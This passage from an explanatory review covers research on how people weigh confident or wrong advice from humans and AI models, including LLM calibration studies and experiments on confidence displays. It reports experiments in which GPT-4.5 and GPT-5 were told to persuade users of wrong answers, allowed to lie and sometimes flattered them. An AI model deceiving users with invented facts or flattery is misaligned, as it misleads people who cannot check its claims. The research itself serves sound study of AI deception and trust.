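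The second study, with 377 participants and five photographs, varied whether people could find out how accurate the adviser was. Some learned this after every photograph, some never did, and some could pay for the information. The table shows how far participants moved towards the advice, where 1 means adopting it completely.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
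|---|---|---|
| Free, after every photograph | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Available at a price | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance, but those in the other two rows are statistically reliable. With free feedback, accuracy mattered much more than confidence, and participants moved 82% of the way towards accurate advisers and 53% towards inaccurate ones. Without feedback, participants had no way to tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, and moved 77% of the way towards the accurate and 79% towards the inaccurate.

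Participants without feedback gave confident advisers an average credibility rating of 3.54, well below the 4.41 that participants with free feedback gave to confident advisers they knew to be accurate. Yet both groups moved equally far towards the advice. Surveying people about their trust in a confident stranger would therefore have underestimated the stranger's influence.

When people had to pay for feedback, only 35% of those with a confident adviser bought it even once, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. Not buying was reasonable, because feedback cost one lottery ticket, half the most that anyone could earn on a photograph, and arrived after the final estimate, so it could help only with later photographs. But the difference means that a confident adviser's mistakes are less likely to come to light. Among people who bought no feedback, those with confident advisers moved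 83% of the way towards the advice, and those with unsure advisers moved 42%. Confidence made no difference among those who did buy feedback, though they had chosen to check and may have been more sceptical from the start.

Sah and colleagues suggest that the size of the overstatement helps to explain why their participants penalised overconfidence and Price and Stone's did not. It is easy to notice that an adviser is overconfident when they are 95% sure and wrong five times out of five, but one who adds 15 points to an honest estimate and is right three times in four may never look overconfident to anyone who isn't keeping a tally. Moderate exaggeration could therefore be safer for an adviser than extreme exaggeration, even when clients see every result.

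### Overconfident colleagues

Colleagues may be more forgiving than jurors. In *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*, Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012) found that overconfident people gained higher status in both short-term and longer-term groups. Group members often cannot learn how able someone really is, so Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) tested what happens when they do. In three studies, after the researchers revealed that some people had been overconfident, group members did not react negatively to them and still viewed them positively.

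This seems to contradict the experiments with witnesses, but status in a group depends on more than whether people believe what someone says. A juror knows only what a witness says, whereas a group member who overrated her ability may still be friendly, hard-working and willing to speak up. Her colleagues can reject one of her answers without respecting her less. If she keeps her status, she may also keep some of its advantages, such as speaking first, at the next meeting, when the group faces a new question and nobody yet knows whether she is right.

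### When nobody learns the right answer

In all the experiments in which overconfident people lost credibility, someone supplied the facts. The victim contradicted the witness, or the researchers revealed the stranger's weight. When no member can prove an answer, the group often lacks this information, sometimes for years or permanently. A jury, for example, may never find out whether its verdict was right. A confident adviser on such questions is in the same position as those in the last row of the table, where accurate and inaccurate advisers had the same influence.

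An adviser's agreement with the judge may partly substitute for feedback. Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) tested whether judges can learn an adviser's quality from how often the adviser agrees with them, especially on answers they are sure of. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people learned the quality of AI advisers only with feedback, but they report that Pescetelli and Yeung's judges could sometimes adapt to a human adviser's quality without it. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) had found something similar. Learning without feedback can work, for example, when the adviser's guesses are much less accurate than the judge's own.

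Some arithmetic shows why agreement is informative and also why it is weak. Suppose a judge answers two-choice questions and is right with probability *p*, while an adviser is right with probability *a*, independently of her. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

rate of agreement = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)

| How often the judge is right | Agreement with an adviser who is right 80% of the time | Agreement with an adviser who is right 60% of the time |
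|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 58% |
| 70% | 62% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 38% | 46% |

A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree slightly more often with the better adviser, but she would need about 300 questions with each adviser to tell the difference clearly from chance. She would need about 70 if she counted only answers she was sure of and was right on 90% of those, or about 40 if she knew the correct answers. A judge who is only guessing learns nothing from agreement, and one who is usually wrong will come to prefer the worse adviser.

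The last row describes the consensually wrong items in Koriat's experiments. The judge's own confidence would make matters worse on these items, because people tend to be surest of the popular mistake. The formula also assumes that the judge and the adviser make independent errors. If both believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, their agreement will make each seem more reliable to the other, and an adviser who correctly says Canberra will seem less reliable to the judge.

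A group that cannot check the answer to a question may do better to test its adviser on questions it can check, as the participants did with the two witnesses to the car accident. The results give the group evidence of whether the adviser's confidence matches his accuracy. This works only to the extent that he judges his own knowledge equally well on both kinds of question. A doctor who knows how sure to be about a broken wrist may still be far too sure about the stock market.

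## Experiments with AI advice that is confident or wrong

Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject is in much the same position as a judge with a human adviser. She can read its answer and its reasons, but often cannot check them. If people treat AI advisers as they treat human ones, users should usually accept confident mistakes that they cannot check. An AI's past mistakes should reduce its influence only if someone reveals them, as happened with Sah and colleagues' advisers. Popular misconceptions should do the most harm, because many users already lean towards the same wrong answer.

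The comparison with people may fail in some ways. Unlike a witness, who can lose the jury's respect by making a mistake, a chatbot has no status to lose, so the risk of embarrassment cannot make it careful. It can also argue fluently for either side of a question, whereas people may struggle to defend an answer they think is wrong. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* quotes the psychologist Danny Oppenheimer, who points out that a furrowed brow or a slow reply can reveal a person's doubts, and that an AI gives fewer such cues.

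In most experiments on these predictions, the AI gave wrong advice, but the researchers did not vary how confident it sounded. These experiments can show whether people accept an AI's mistakes, but not whether its confidence persuades them.

### How language models' confidence relates to their accuracy

Following an AI's confidence makes sense only if the AI is more confident when it is right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models from 2024 and 2025. The models answered questions and stated how likely their answers were to be correct. On average they were 88% confident and right 79% of the time.

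The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where they got 59% right, but nearly all of them were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, the researchers asked the models to guess how long a person of a given age and sex would live, and how likely the guess was to be within a certain margin. The researchers took the true probabilities from official life tables. With a margin of one year, the models were 34% confident on average, but their guesses had only a 10% chance of being within it. With a margin of 20 years, they were 81% confident and the true figure was 92%.

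People show the same pattern. According to Michael and colleagues, this happens because confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. A model that gave 80% confidence on every question would be overconfident by 30 points on a test where it got half the answers right, and underconfident by 15 points on one where it got 95% right. Its overconfidence on one test would therefore be a poor guide to its overconfidence on another.

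On the questions about life expectancy, stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability for the five models marketed as reasoning models, compared with 0.48 for the other six. But the wording of these questions makes their difficulty clear, since a margin of one year is harder to meet than one of 20. Many questions that people ask a chatbot are not worded in a way that shows how hard they are.

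A model's confidence also depends on who seems to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six openly available models exam questions with an answer already filled in, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. They then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. When the models gave a percentage, it was 18 points higher on average for answers that appeared to be their own. The difference was 11 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and 8 points for the original six models on a test about common misconceptions.

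Each exam question had four possible answers, only one of them correct, so a model's confidence in the four should have added up to 100%. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the answers as the model's own, the average total was between about 200% and 315%, depending on how they asked. When they presented the answers as the user's, it was between 135% and 243%. The researchers recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it is to be right, because this made the models less overconfident and better calibrated.

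Models may also remain overconfident after doing badly. Bittel describes a study by Trent Cash and colleagues in which people and chatbots estimated their scores on several tasks, both beforehand and afterwards. Both groups were overconfident at first. People then lowered their estimates, while the chatbots tended, if anything, to raise theirs. In a drawing game, Google's Gemini predicted it would recognise about 10 of 20 sketches, recognised fewer than one on average, and then estimated it had recognised 14.

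### Assistants that were always right or always wrong

Jones and colleagues tested whether people notice that an AI is unreliable. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge without looking anything up. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone takes a rock out of a canoe and puts it in the pool. It falls, because the floating canoe has to displace enough water to support the rock's weight, while a rock on the bottom displaces only its own volume. In a preliminary test, only 19% of students got this right.

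Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to be as persuasive as possible and allowed to lie. Participants knew only that the adviser might not always be correct. Over the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. It agreed with the participant's first answer on two of these four questions and disagreed on the other two. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer.

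The 123 students in Experiment 1 learned the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 in Experiment 2 never did. Both experiments ended with a question the student had been unsure about. Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. It ended with the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer on that question. Some of these students saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. Experiment 4 recruited adults online, gave them all feedback, and compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Its last question was one that participants had felt sure about, whether or not they had been right.

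The table shows the percentage of participants who adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation, grouped by the adviser's record in the first four.

| Experiment | Feedback | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: unsure of the last answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: unsure of the last answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: sure of the last answer, and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
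| 3: sure of the last answer, and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: sure of the last answer, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: sure of the last answer, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

In Experiment 3, 48% of participants without feedback followed the always-wrong assistant and 38% followed the always-right one. It is unclear whether they trusted the always-wrong assistant more, because the two groups had only 97 people and the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from about 30 points in favour of the always-wrong assistant to 10 points in favour of the always-right one. The "always-right" assistant was right only until the last conversation, when the 38% who followed it gave up a correct answer for a wrong one.

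The safer conclusion is that the assistant's record made little or no difference without feedback and a large difference with it. Experiment 3 is the best evidence because it also produced a 46-point gap in favour of the always-right assistant when participants received feedback. This supports the prediction that a poor record matters only when someone reveals it.

The assistants in Experiment 2 were about as persuasive as the always-right assistant in Experiment 1, although users had seen no proof that the Experiment 2 assistants were ever right. People therefore seem to have trusted the AI from the start and lost trust when they learned of its mistakes. In Experiment 4, too, 83% of participants who disagreed with the AI in their first conversation switched to its answer, compared with 50% for human advisers.

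Many participants in Experiment 1 still followed an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row. Some would have changed their answer anyway because they were barely sure of it. Jones and colleagues estimated the chance of such a switch as (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the person's confidence on a scale from 0 for a pure guess to 1 for certainty. Average confidence in the last answer was 0.21, so about 40% would have switched by chance. With the always-wrong assistant, 61% switched, which is reliably more, yet participants rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. As with Sah and colleagues' advisers, what people said about a source understated its influence on them.

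### What participants could and could not learn

The experiments may underestimate how much people can learn about an adviser without feedback, because participants could not judge the assistant by how often it agreed with them. Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each participant had got two right and two wrong, and the assistant agreed with two of the four answers whatever its record. People who consult an AI about their own field could probably learn more from how often it agrees with them.

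Even with feedback, participants did not know why the assistant was wrong. In Experiment 1, they thought honest mistakes and instructions to mislead them were about equally likely explanations for the always-wrong assistant's answers. A user who thinks an AI is merely careless may keep trusting it on questions where it seems knowledgeable, but an AI with other aims could be least reliable on those questions.

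The AI in Experiment 4 lost more influence from a mixed record than human advisers did (35 percentage points compared with 6). Users still track an AI's reputation when they learn of its mistakes, even though it may have no status to protect. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect software to be more consistent than a person. The human advisers also had to defend answers that the researchers chose for them, often on subjects they knew little about, so their explanations may have cancelled out the benefit of a good record.

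The overall success rates of 83% for AI advisers and 65% for human advisers also come from Experiment 4. They cover all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start. In the last conversation, where the adviser always disagreed, the rates work out to about 71% and 48%.

### Why correct answers had little advantage

Every question had a correct answer, but in the last conversations of Experiments 1 and 2, the AI was no more persuasive when it argued for that answer than when it argued for a wrong one. Across the first and last conversations of all four experiments combined, it persuaded people of correct answers 81% of the time and wrong ones 71% of the time. In those conversations, the assistant's record did not depend on whether its current answer was true.

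Most of this advantage came from people who were already confident. Jones and colleagues estimate that the truth had an advantage of about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their first answer, and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. Between those two confidence levels, the AI's success rate at misleading people who were right fell from 82% to 60%, while its success rate at correcting people who were wrong fell only from 83% to 77%.

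By contrast, many people switched from wrong answers to right ones after reading Trouche and colleagues' printed arguments, but almost none switched the other way. This is probably because people with right answers in Trouche and colleagues' main tests could also justify them. Jones and colleagues' participants were right on 49% of two-choice questions, no better than guessing, and many who started with the right answer had no proof of it.

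They also had no way to check the assistant's facts. When GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 argued for a wrong answer, 94% of the conversations contained a false statement, compared with 7% when it argued for a correct one. A physics argument can be logically sound but start from an invented number. Some of the false statements supported correct answers. On a question about whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real ball, the AI repeatedly said that Mount Everest would be about 0.15 millimetres tall, when the true figure is about 0.04. A reader would have needed a calculator and the right measurements to correct this.

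When a proof was short and needed no outside facts, GPT-4.5 often abandoned the answer it was told to argue for. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as it is on day 10. The answer is day 9, because the starter doubles once more by day 10. When told to argue for day 5, the model gave up in 54% of conversations. This question accounted for nearly half of all the times an AI gave up. Across all conversations in which the AI and the participant had disagreed, the AI prevailed 71% of the time if it held its position and 8% if it gave up.

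GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations. The researchers had already removed the sourdough question and others on which GPT-4.5 often gave up, but on the remaining questions GPT-4.5 had still given up in 4.6% of the conversations where it had to defend a wrong answer. GPT-5 therefore seems to have followed its instructions more strictly, which would give users one less sign that it was wrong.

Human advisers were much worse than the AI at defending wrong answers. In the last conversation of Experiment 4, they succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for a correct answer and 33% when arguing for a wrong one, compared with 78% and 63% for the AI. People who had to argue for a wrong answer after choosing the right one themselves succeeded only 26% of the time. This fits the idea that an AI's fluency removes a cue that listeners get from people. However, the gap between success with correct and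 wrong answers did not differ enough between the AI and human advisers to rule out chance.

Arguments still helped somewhat. In Experiment 3, when students without feedback disagreed with the assistant in the first four conversations, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. The one-line hints gave no argument, and correct hints did no better than wrong ones. But students who had resisted a false argument did not become more sceptical of the assistant in their last conversation.

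Jones and colleagues did not vary how confident the AI sounded, so these results do not show that its confidence persuaded students. The hints are some evidence against that explanation. Each hint stated "The correct answer is", followed by the answer, with no sign of doubt. Hints persuaded 17% of students in the last round, while conversations, in which the AI could give reasons, answer objections and flatter the user, persuaded 42%. Persuasion succeeded more often when the assistant's first message contained flattery, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random.

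### Giving up "I don't know"

Jones and colleagues' participants had to choose one of two answers. Outside an experiment, people can also say they don't know, which may be the best response to a question they cannot check. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, that allowed this response. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose them because the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong.

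Some participants had no access to an AI. In the first four experiments, the others could ask for the AI's answer to each question, and in the fifth (Study 4) they saw it automatically. In the last three experiments, some participants also gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for saying they didn't know. The table gives the percentage of questions on which participants said they didn't know or left the answer blank, and the percentage they answered correctly.

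| Study | Money at stake | "Don't know", no AI | "Don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
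| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 4 without payment, people without AI got 38% of the questions wrong, and people who saw the AI's answers got 92% wrong. About 34 percentage points of the increase came from questions on which people would otherwise have said they didn't know, and the other 20 from questions they would otherwise have answered correctly.

Financial incentives reduced the harm from AI advice, but most of it remained. When money was at stake, people who could choose whether to consult the AI consulted it on fewer questions (4.9 instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3). Payment raised the accuracy of people with AI by 5 to 7 points in all three studies, but they still did much worse than people without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would make people without AI more willing to say that they didn't know, and that AI would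 weaken this effect. They found no sign that AI weakened it in any of the three studies. At the rates in Study 4, someone with AI would lose about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with about 4 cents for someone without it.

When a right answer earns as much as a wrong answer loses, answering makes money on average only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. In Study 2, people with money at stake were 38% confident on average without AI and 74% confident with it. Given that confidence, people with AI mostly made a reasonable choice when they answered. Their mistake was being too confident, and reminding them that wrong answers cost money does not correct that.

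Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was wrong, the fall in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible reliance on a good tool. But participants had no way to know that this AI was bad at these questions, so relying on it may still have been sensible. Leading models of 2026 often answered five of the six correctly, and someone used to a better chatbot might reasonably have expected good advice. The experiments show that people cannot tell when the advice is wrong and rarely hold back in case it is.

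The experiments also had no group that received wrong answers from a person or a book, so the effect may not be specific to AI. People might have said "I don't know" more often if the AI had given the same answers and said it was guessing, but the experiments did not test that.

Advice that leaves out something important can also increase people's confidence. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip. The advice consisted of plans from a version of GPT-4, each with a key step removed by the researchers. In their second study, they randomly assigned 300 people to receive the advice or not. Receiving it increased people's confidence in the AI and in themselves. People who chose to take or use advice wrote more detailed plans, but they did not check the advice thoroughly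 and missed important information. A missing step may be particularly hard to notice because there is no false statement to question.

### When the AI's confidence varies

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues (2025) in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence that an AI expressed. Those who had worked with a highly confident AI remained more confident after they stopped working with it. Immediate feedback on their answers weakened the effect but did not remove it.

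This resembles confidence matching between two people. An AI user who feels unsure has a reason to look an answer up, but she may lose that reason if she takes on the AI's confidence. She may then repeat the answer to colleagues, who could mistake her certainty for a sign that she knows something herself.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a smaller effect in the same direction. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's average confidence in their decisions was about 5.9 when the AI was highly certain and 5.6 when it was less certain. They were also slightly more confident when its advice was correct. But if the AI was less certain about harder questions, people may have been responding partly to the questions' difficulty.

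These results are evidence that an AI's confidence affects how sure people feel, but they don't measure how many people would give up a right answer for a wrong one because the AI sounded sure. The length of an AI's explanation may matter too. Koch cites experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers but no better at telling which answers were right.

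### Expert teams with two AI advisers

People do much better with fallible AI when they know the subject and can compare sources. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised quiz tournaments for 23 experienced players in nine teams. On the questions that teams answered together, the players first agreed on an answer. They then saw two AI systems' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer.

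The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen AI was right 59.4% of the time, and the final answers were right 81.7% of the time. A team that always picked the better of its two AI answers would have reached 77.6%. The players or at least one AI started with the right answer on 81.2% of questions. The final figure is slightly higher because teams sometimes found a right answer that neither the players nor the AIs had suggested at first.

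In Gor and colleagues' tournament, teams that had the correct answer switched to an AI's wrong one only 1.7% of the time. The rates in Jones and colleagues' experiments were far higher, but the conditions were very different. Gor and colleagues' AI systems were built to answer correctly and sometimes agreed with the players. The players also discussed the answers with one another, competed for prizes and saw how the systems performed over several rounds. When the two AIs disagreed, the teams' success in picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament.

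Confidence scores contributed little to this success. An observer who reviewed recordings of the games found that when teams revised an answer, they relied on agreement between the AIs in 55% of decisions, on their own knowledge in 35%, and on confidence scores in 2%. The few decisions that relied on the scores were right 52.3% of the time. Teams were comparing scores from different systems, and "90%" from one system might not mean the same as "90%" from another. The researchers did not vary the scores, so they cannot say how teams would have used better ones.

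One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen with 87%. The team had already chosen nitrogen and kept it. Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so the midpoint is element 7, nitrogen. Players who knew the atomic numbers could check the answer and did not need to compare the AIs' confidence scores.

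Most quiz questions do not allow such a complete proof, but their clues give players something to check. Explanations that cited specific clues made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. Players were also drawn to explanations that contained quotations or shared words with the question, even though coherent reasoning was a better sign that an AI was right.

The teams did worst when an AI repeated their mistake. When one AI supported a team's wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. Overall, teams missed only 3.9% of their opportunities to replace a wrong answer with an AI's correct one.

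This evidence comes closest to testing the prediction that popular misconceptions are the worst case. It supports the idea that a shared mistake is hard to correct, but Gor and colleagues did not sort their questions by how many people get them wrong. Jones and colleagues' main analyses combined questions that most students got wrong with ones that most got right, and Marcoccia and colleagues asked about obscure details, not common beliefs. A direct test would need an AI that gives the popular wrong answer to some questions and an unpopular wrong answer to others. A widely used chatbot that had learned a popular misconception from human writing would confirm the mistake for most people who asked about it.

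## Experiments that change how AI confidence is shown

Gor and colleagues showed quiz players each AI's confidence scores but did not vary them. Other researchers have changed how an AI presents its confidence by adding percentages, hedges such as "I'm not sure", or coloured marks on doubtful words, then measured how people used its advice.

A display can change how much people trust an AI without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose an AI is right on 70% of two-choice questions. A user accepts 90% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong, and picks the other option when she rejects one. If a warning lowers her acceptance rate to 60% for right and wrong answers alike, her accuracy falls from 66% to 54%. She accepts fewer wrong answers only because she accepts fewer answers overall.

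A confidence display can also help people recognise weak AI answers without improving their decisions, if they have no better answers to use instead. Experiments therefore need to measure trust, the ability to tell strong answers from weak ones, and final decisions separately.

### Early experiments with scores and hedges

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, showed people an AI's confidence in each of its recommendations. According to Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions did not improve. They struggled with the same cases as the AI, so doubting it did not lead them to a better answer.

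Suppose, for example, that an AI is right on 90% of the questions it marks "high confidence" and 50% of those it marks "low confidence", with equal numbers of each. Someone who always follows it will be right 70% of the time. A user who is right on 60% of both kinds can raise her accuracy to 75% by following the AI when its confidence is high and trusting herself when it is low. But if she is right on only 40% of the low-confidence questions, the same strategy gives her 65%, and she would do better to ignore the display and always follow the AI.

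Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, compared the effects of an AI's stated confidence and the accuracy people observed. According to Poelitz and colleagues, stated confidence affected whether people believed the AI was right, but observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its answers. Sah and colleagues had found much the same with human advisers when feedback was free.

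In an experiment described in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found that verbal hedges made people less confident in an AI's answers and less likely to accept them. Later accounts differ on whether hedging also made people more accurate. Poelitz and colleagues report no improvement, while Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, cite the experiment as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can raise accuracy. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, report that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but...".

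People respond to small differences in wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues measured how often people would rely on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". It was 68% for "I would answer it's", although that phrase doesn't express a level of confidence. The trivia task did not use real answers from a language model, so it tested how people interpret the phrases, but not whether a model that uses them deserves their trust.

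### How much of a model's confidence reaches its users

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared a model's internal confidence with the impression users get from its explanations. A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to 100%. For short-answer trivia questions, they let the model answer and then asked it whether that answer was true or false. They calculated its confidence by dividing the probability it gave to "true" by the combined probability of "true" and "false".

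The experiments tested GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 on multiple-choice questions and a version of GPT-4o on trivia. The researchers chose questions from across the range of the models' internal confidence, which made the questions harder than usual. GPT-4o, for example, correctly answered 85% of a large sample of trivia questions but only 63% of those in the experiment.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations, without seeing the models' internal confidence, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. In the second, 179 people read explanations that described the model as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer, regardless of its internal confidence. To estimate the effect of matching the wording to the internal confidence, the researchers then kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. The table compares the results. Calibration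 error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, without squaring.

| Model | Measure | Internal confidence | Users, ordinary explanations | Users, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Discrimination | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM2 | Discrimination | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | Discrimination | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
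| PaLM2 | Calibration error | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | Calibration error | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Users could barely tell right answers from wrong ones when they read ordinary explanations, even though the models' probabilities separated the two fairly well. Explanations worded to match the model's confidence closed about a third to two-thirds of the gap between users and models in telling right answers from wrong ones.

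These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between the three wordings to give the best results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the best rule used "not sure" up to 65% internal confidence and "sure" above 75%. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, discrimination for GPT-3.5 was 0.65 and calibration error was 0.20, which is still better than with ordinary explanations. On the other hand, no participant used a system whose wording consistently matched its internal confidence, and people who did might come to rely on it more.

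Telling a model to sound unsure can also change the reasons it gives. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity just after they collide and stick together. When told to explain why it was not sure, it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Participants may therefore have been reacting to a bad argument as well as to a hedge. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less sure, and discrimination improved by a similar amount.

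The result Koch cited about longer explanations also comes from the second experiment. Long explanations, which had a median of 115 words in the GPT-3.5 version, raised users' confidence but not their discrimination. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and how sure it was, a difference that could easily be chance. A detailed explanation can thus raise trust much as a confident tone does.

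Participants answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after seeing the AI's answer, and they were no more accurate when its wording matched the model's confidence. They were right 51% of the time with GPT-3.5, which was right 52% of the time, and 45% of the time with PaLM2, which was right 47% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that better wording helped people recognise doubtful answers, but that people did not know enough to replace those answers with better ones.

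The results suggest that participants knew something about the questions, but not enough to improve on the AI's answers by changing them. When they changed an answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of the same questions. The AI was wrong on the other 61%, and participants corrected about 54% of these mistakes. Random guessing among the three remaining options would have corrected only a third.

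Matched wording requires a model to put its confidence into words, which most models still do poorly. Tao and colleagues converted the hedges in models' answers into numbers and compared them with accuracy. On one set of factual questions, the ordinary wording of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had a discrimination of only 0.54. This rose to 0.60 when they told it to hedge if unsure, and to 0.74 when they asked for a number instead. Careful prompts and further training also made other models' wording more informative.

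### Learning what an AI's confidence means

If an AI's confidence is misleading in a consistent way, users may be able to correct for it. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people who each completed 50 trials. On every trial, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour the AI judged to have the most dots and how confident it was. They then judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether they were correct. The colours always had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time.

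Each participant used one of four versions of the AI. The table gives each version's typical confidence and how often participants correctly judged whether it was right.

| Version of the AI | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Participants' accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
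| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an AI's overconfidence or underconfidence about as well as they learned to use the standard version. They accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten.

The reversed version, in which high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, was much harder to learn. Average accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions. Li and Steyvers counted participants as failing if they were right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials.

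A simple learning model reproduces these results. It assumes that people translate the AI's stated confidence into a perceived chance that it is right, as follows:

log-odds of perceived chance = *b* + *w* × log-odds of stated confidence

Here *b* is general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly its stated confidence affects the user. At the start, *b* averaged 0.60 and *w* averaged 0.69, so people treated a stated confidence of 50% as a 65% chance of being right. After each trial, the model adjusts both by a fraction of the prediction error, which is the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) minus the chance the user perceived. The change in *w* also depends on the log-odds of the stated confidence, so it is larger when that confidence is far from 50%.

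Suppose someone with the average starting values sees the reversed AI make a mistake at 70% confidence. She had given it a 77% chance of being right, so the prediction error is −0.77. Participants who learned the reversed pattern had a learning rate of 0.50 for *w* after mistakes. At that rate, her *w* would fall from 0.69 to 0.37 after this one trial. Several more such mistakes would make it negative, and she would start to treat high confidence as a sign that the AI is wrong. Participants who failed to learn the pattern had a rate of only 0.015, which would leave her *w* at 0.68.

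This is the best evidence that users can cope with poorly calibrated confidence, as with the braggart in the first section, whose "90%" always meant "wrong". However, the AI's confidence in this experiment separated its right and wrong answers almost perfectly, so a user who knew the pattern could have judged 97% of its answers correctly. With a discrimination of 0.75, about the level of GPT-3.5's internal confidence, even a user who had learned the pattern perfectly would reach only about 68% in a task like this. Learning would also be slower, because many trials would contradict the pattern.

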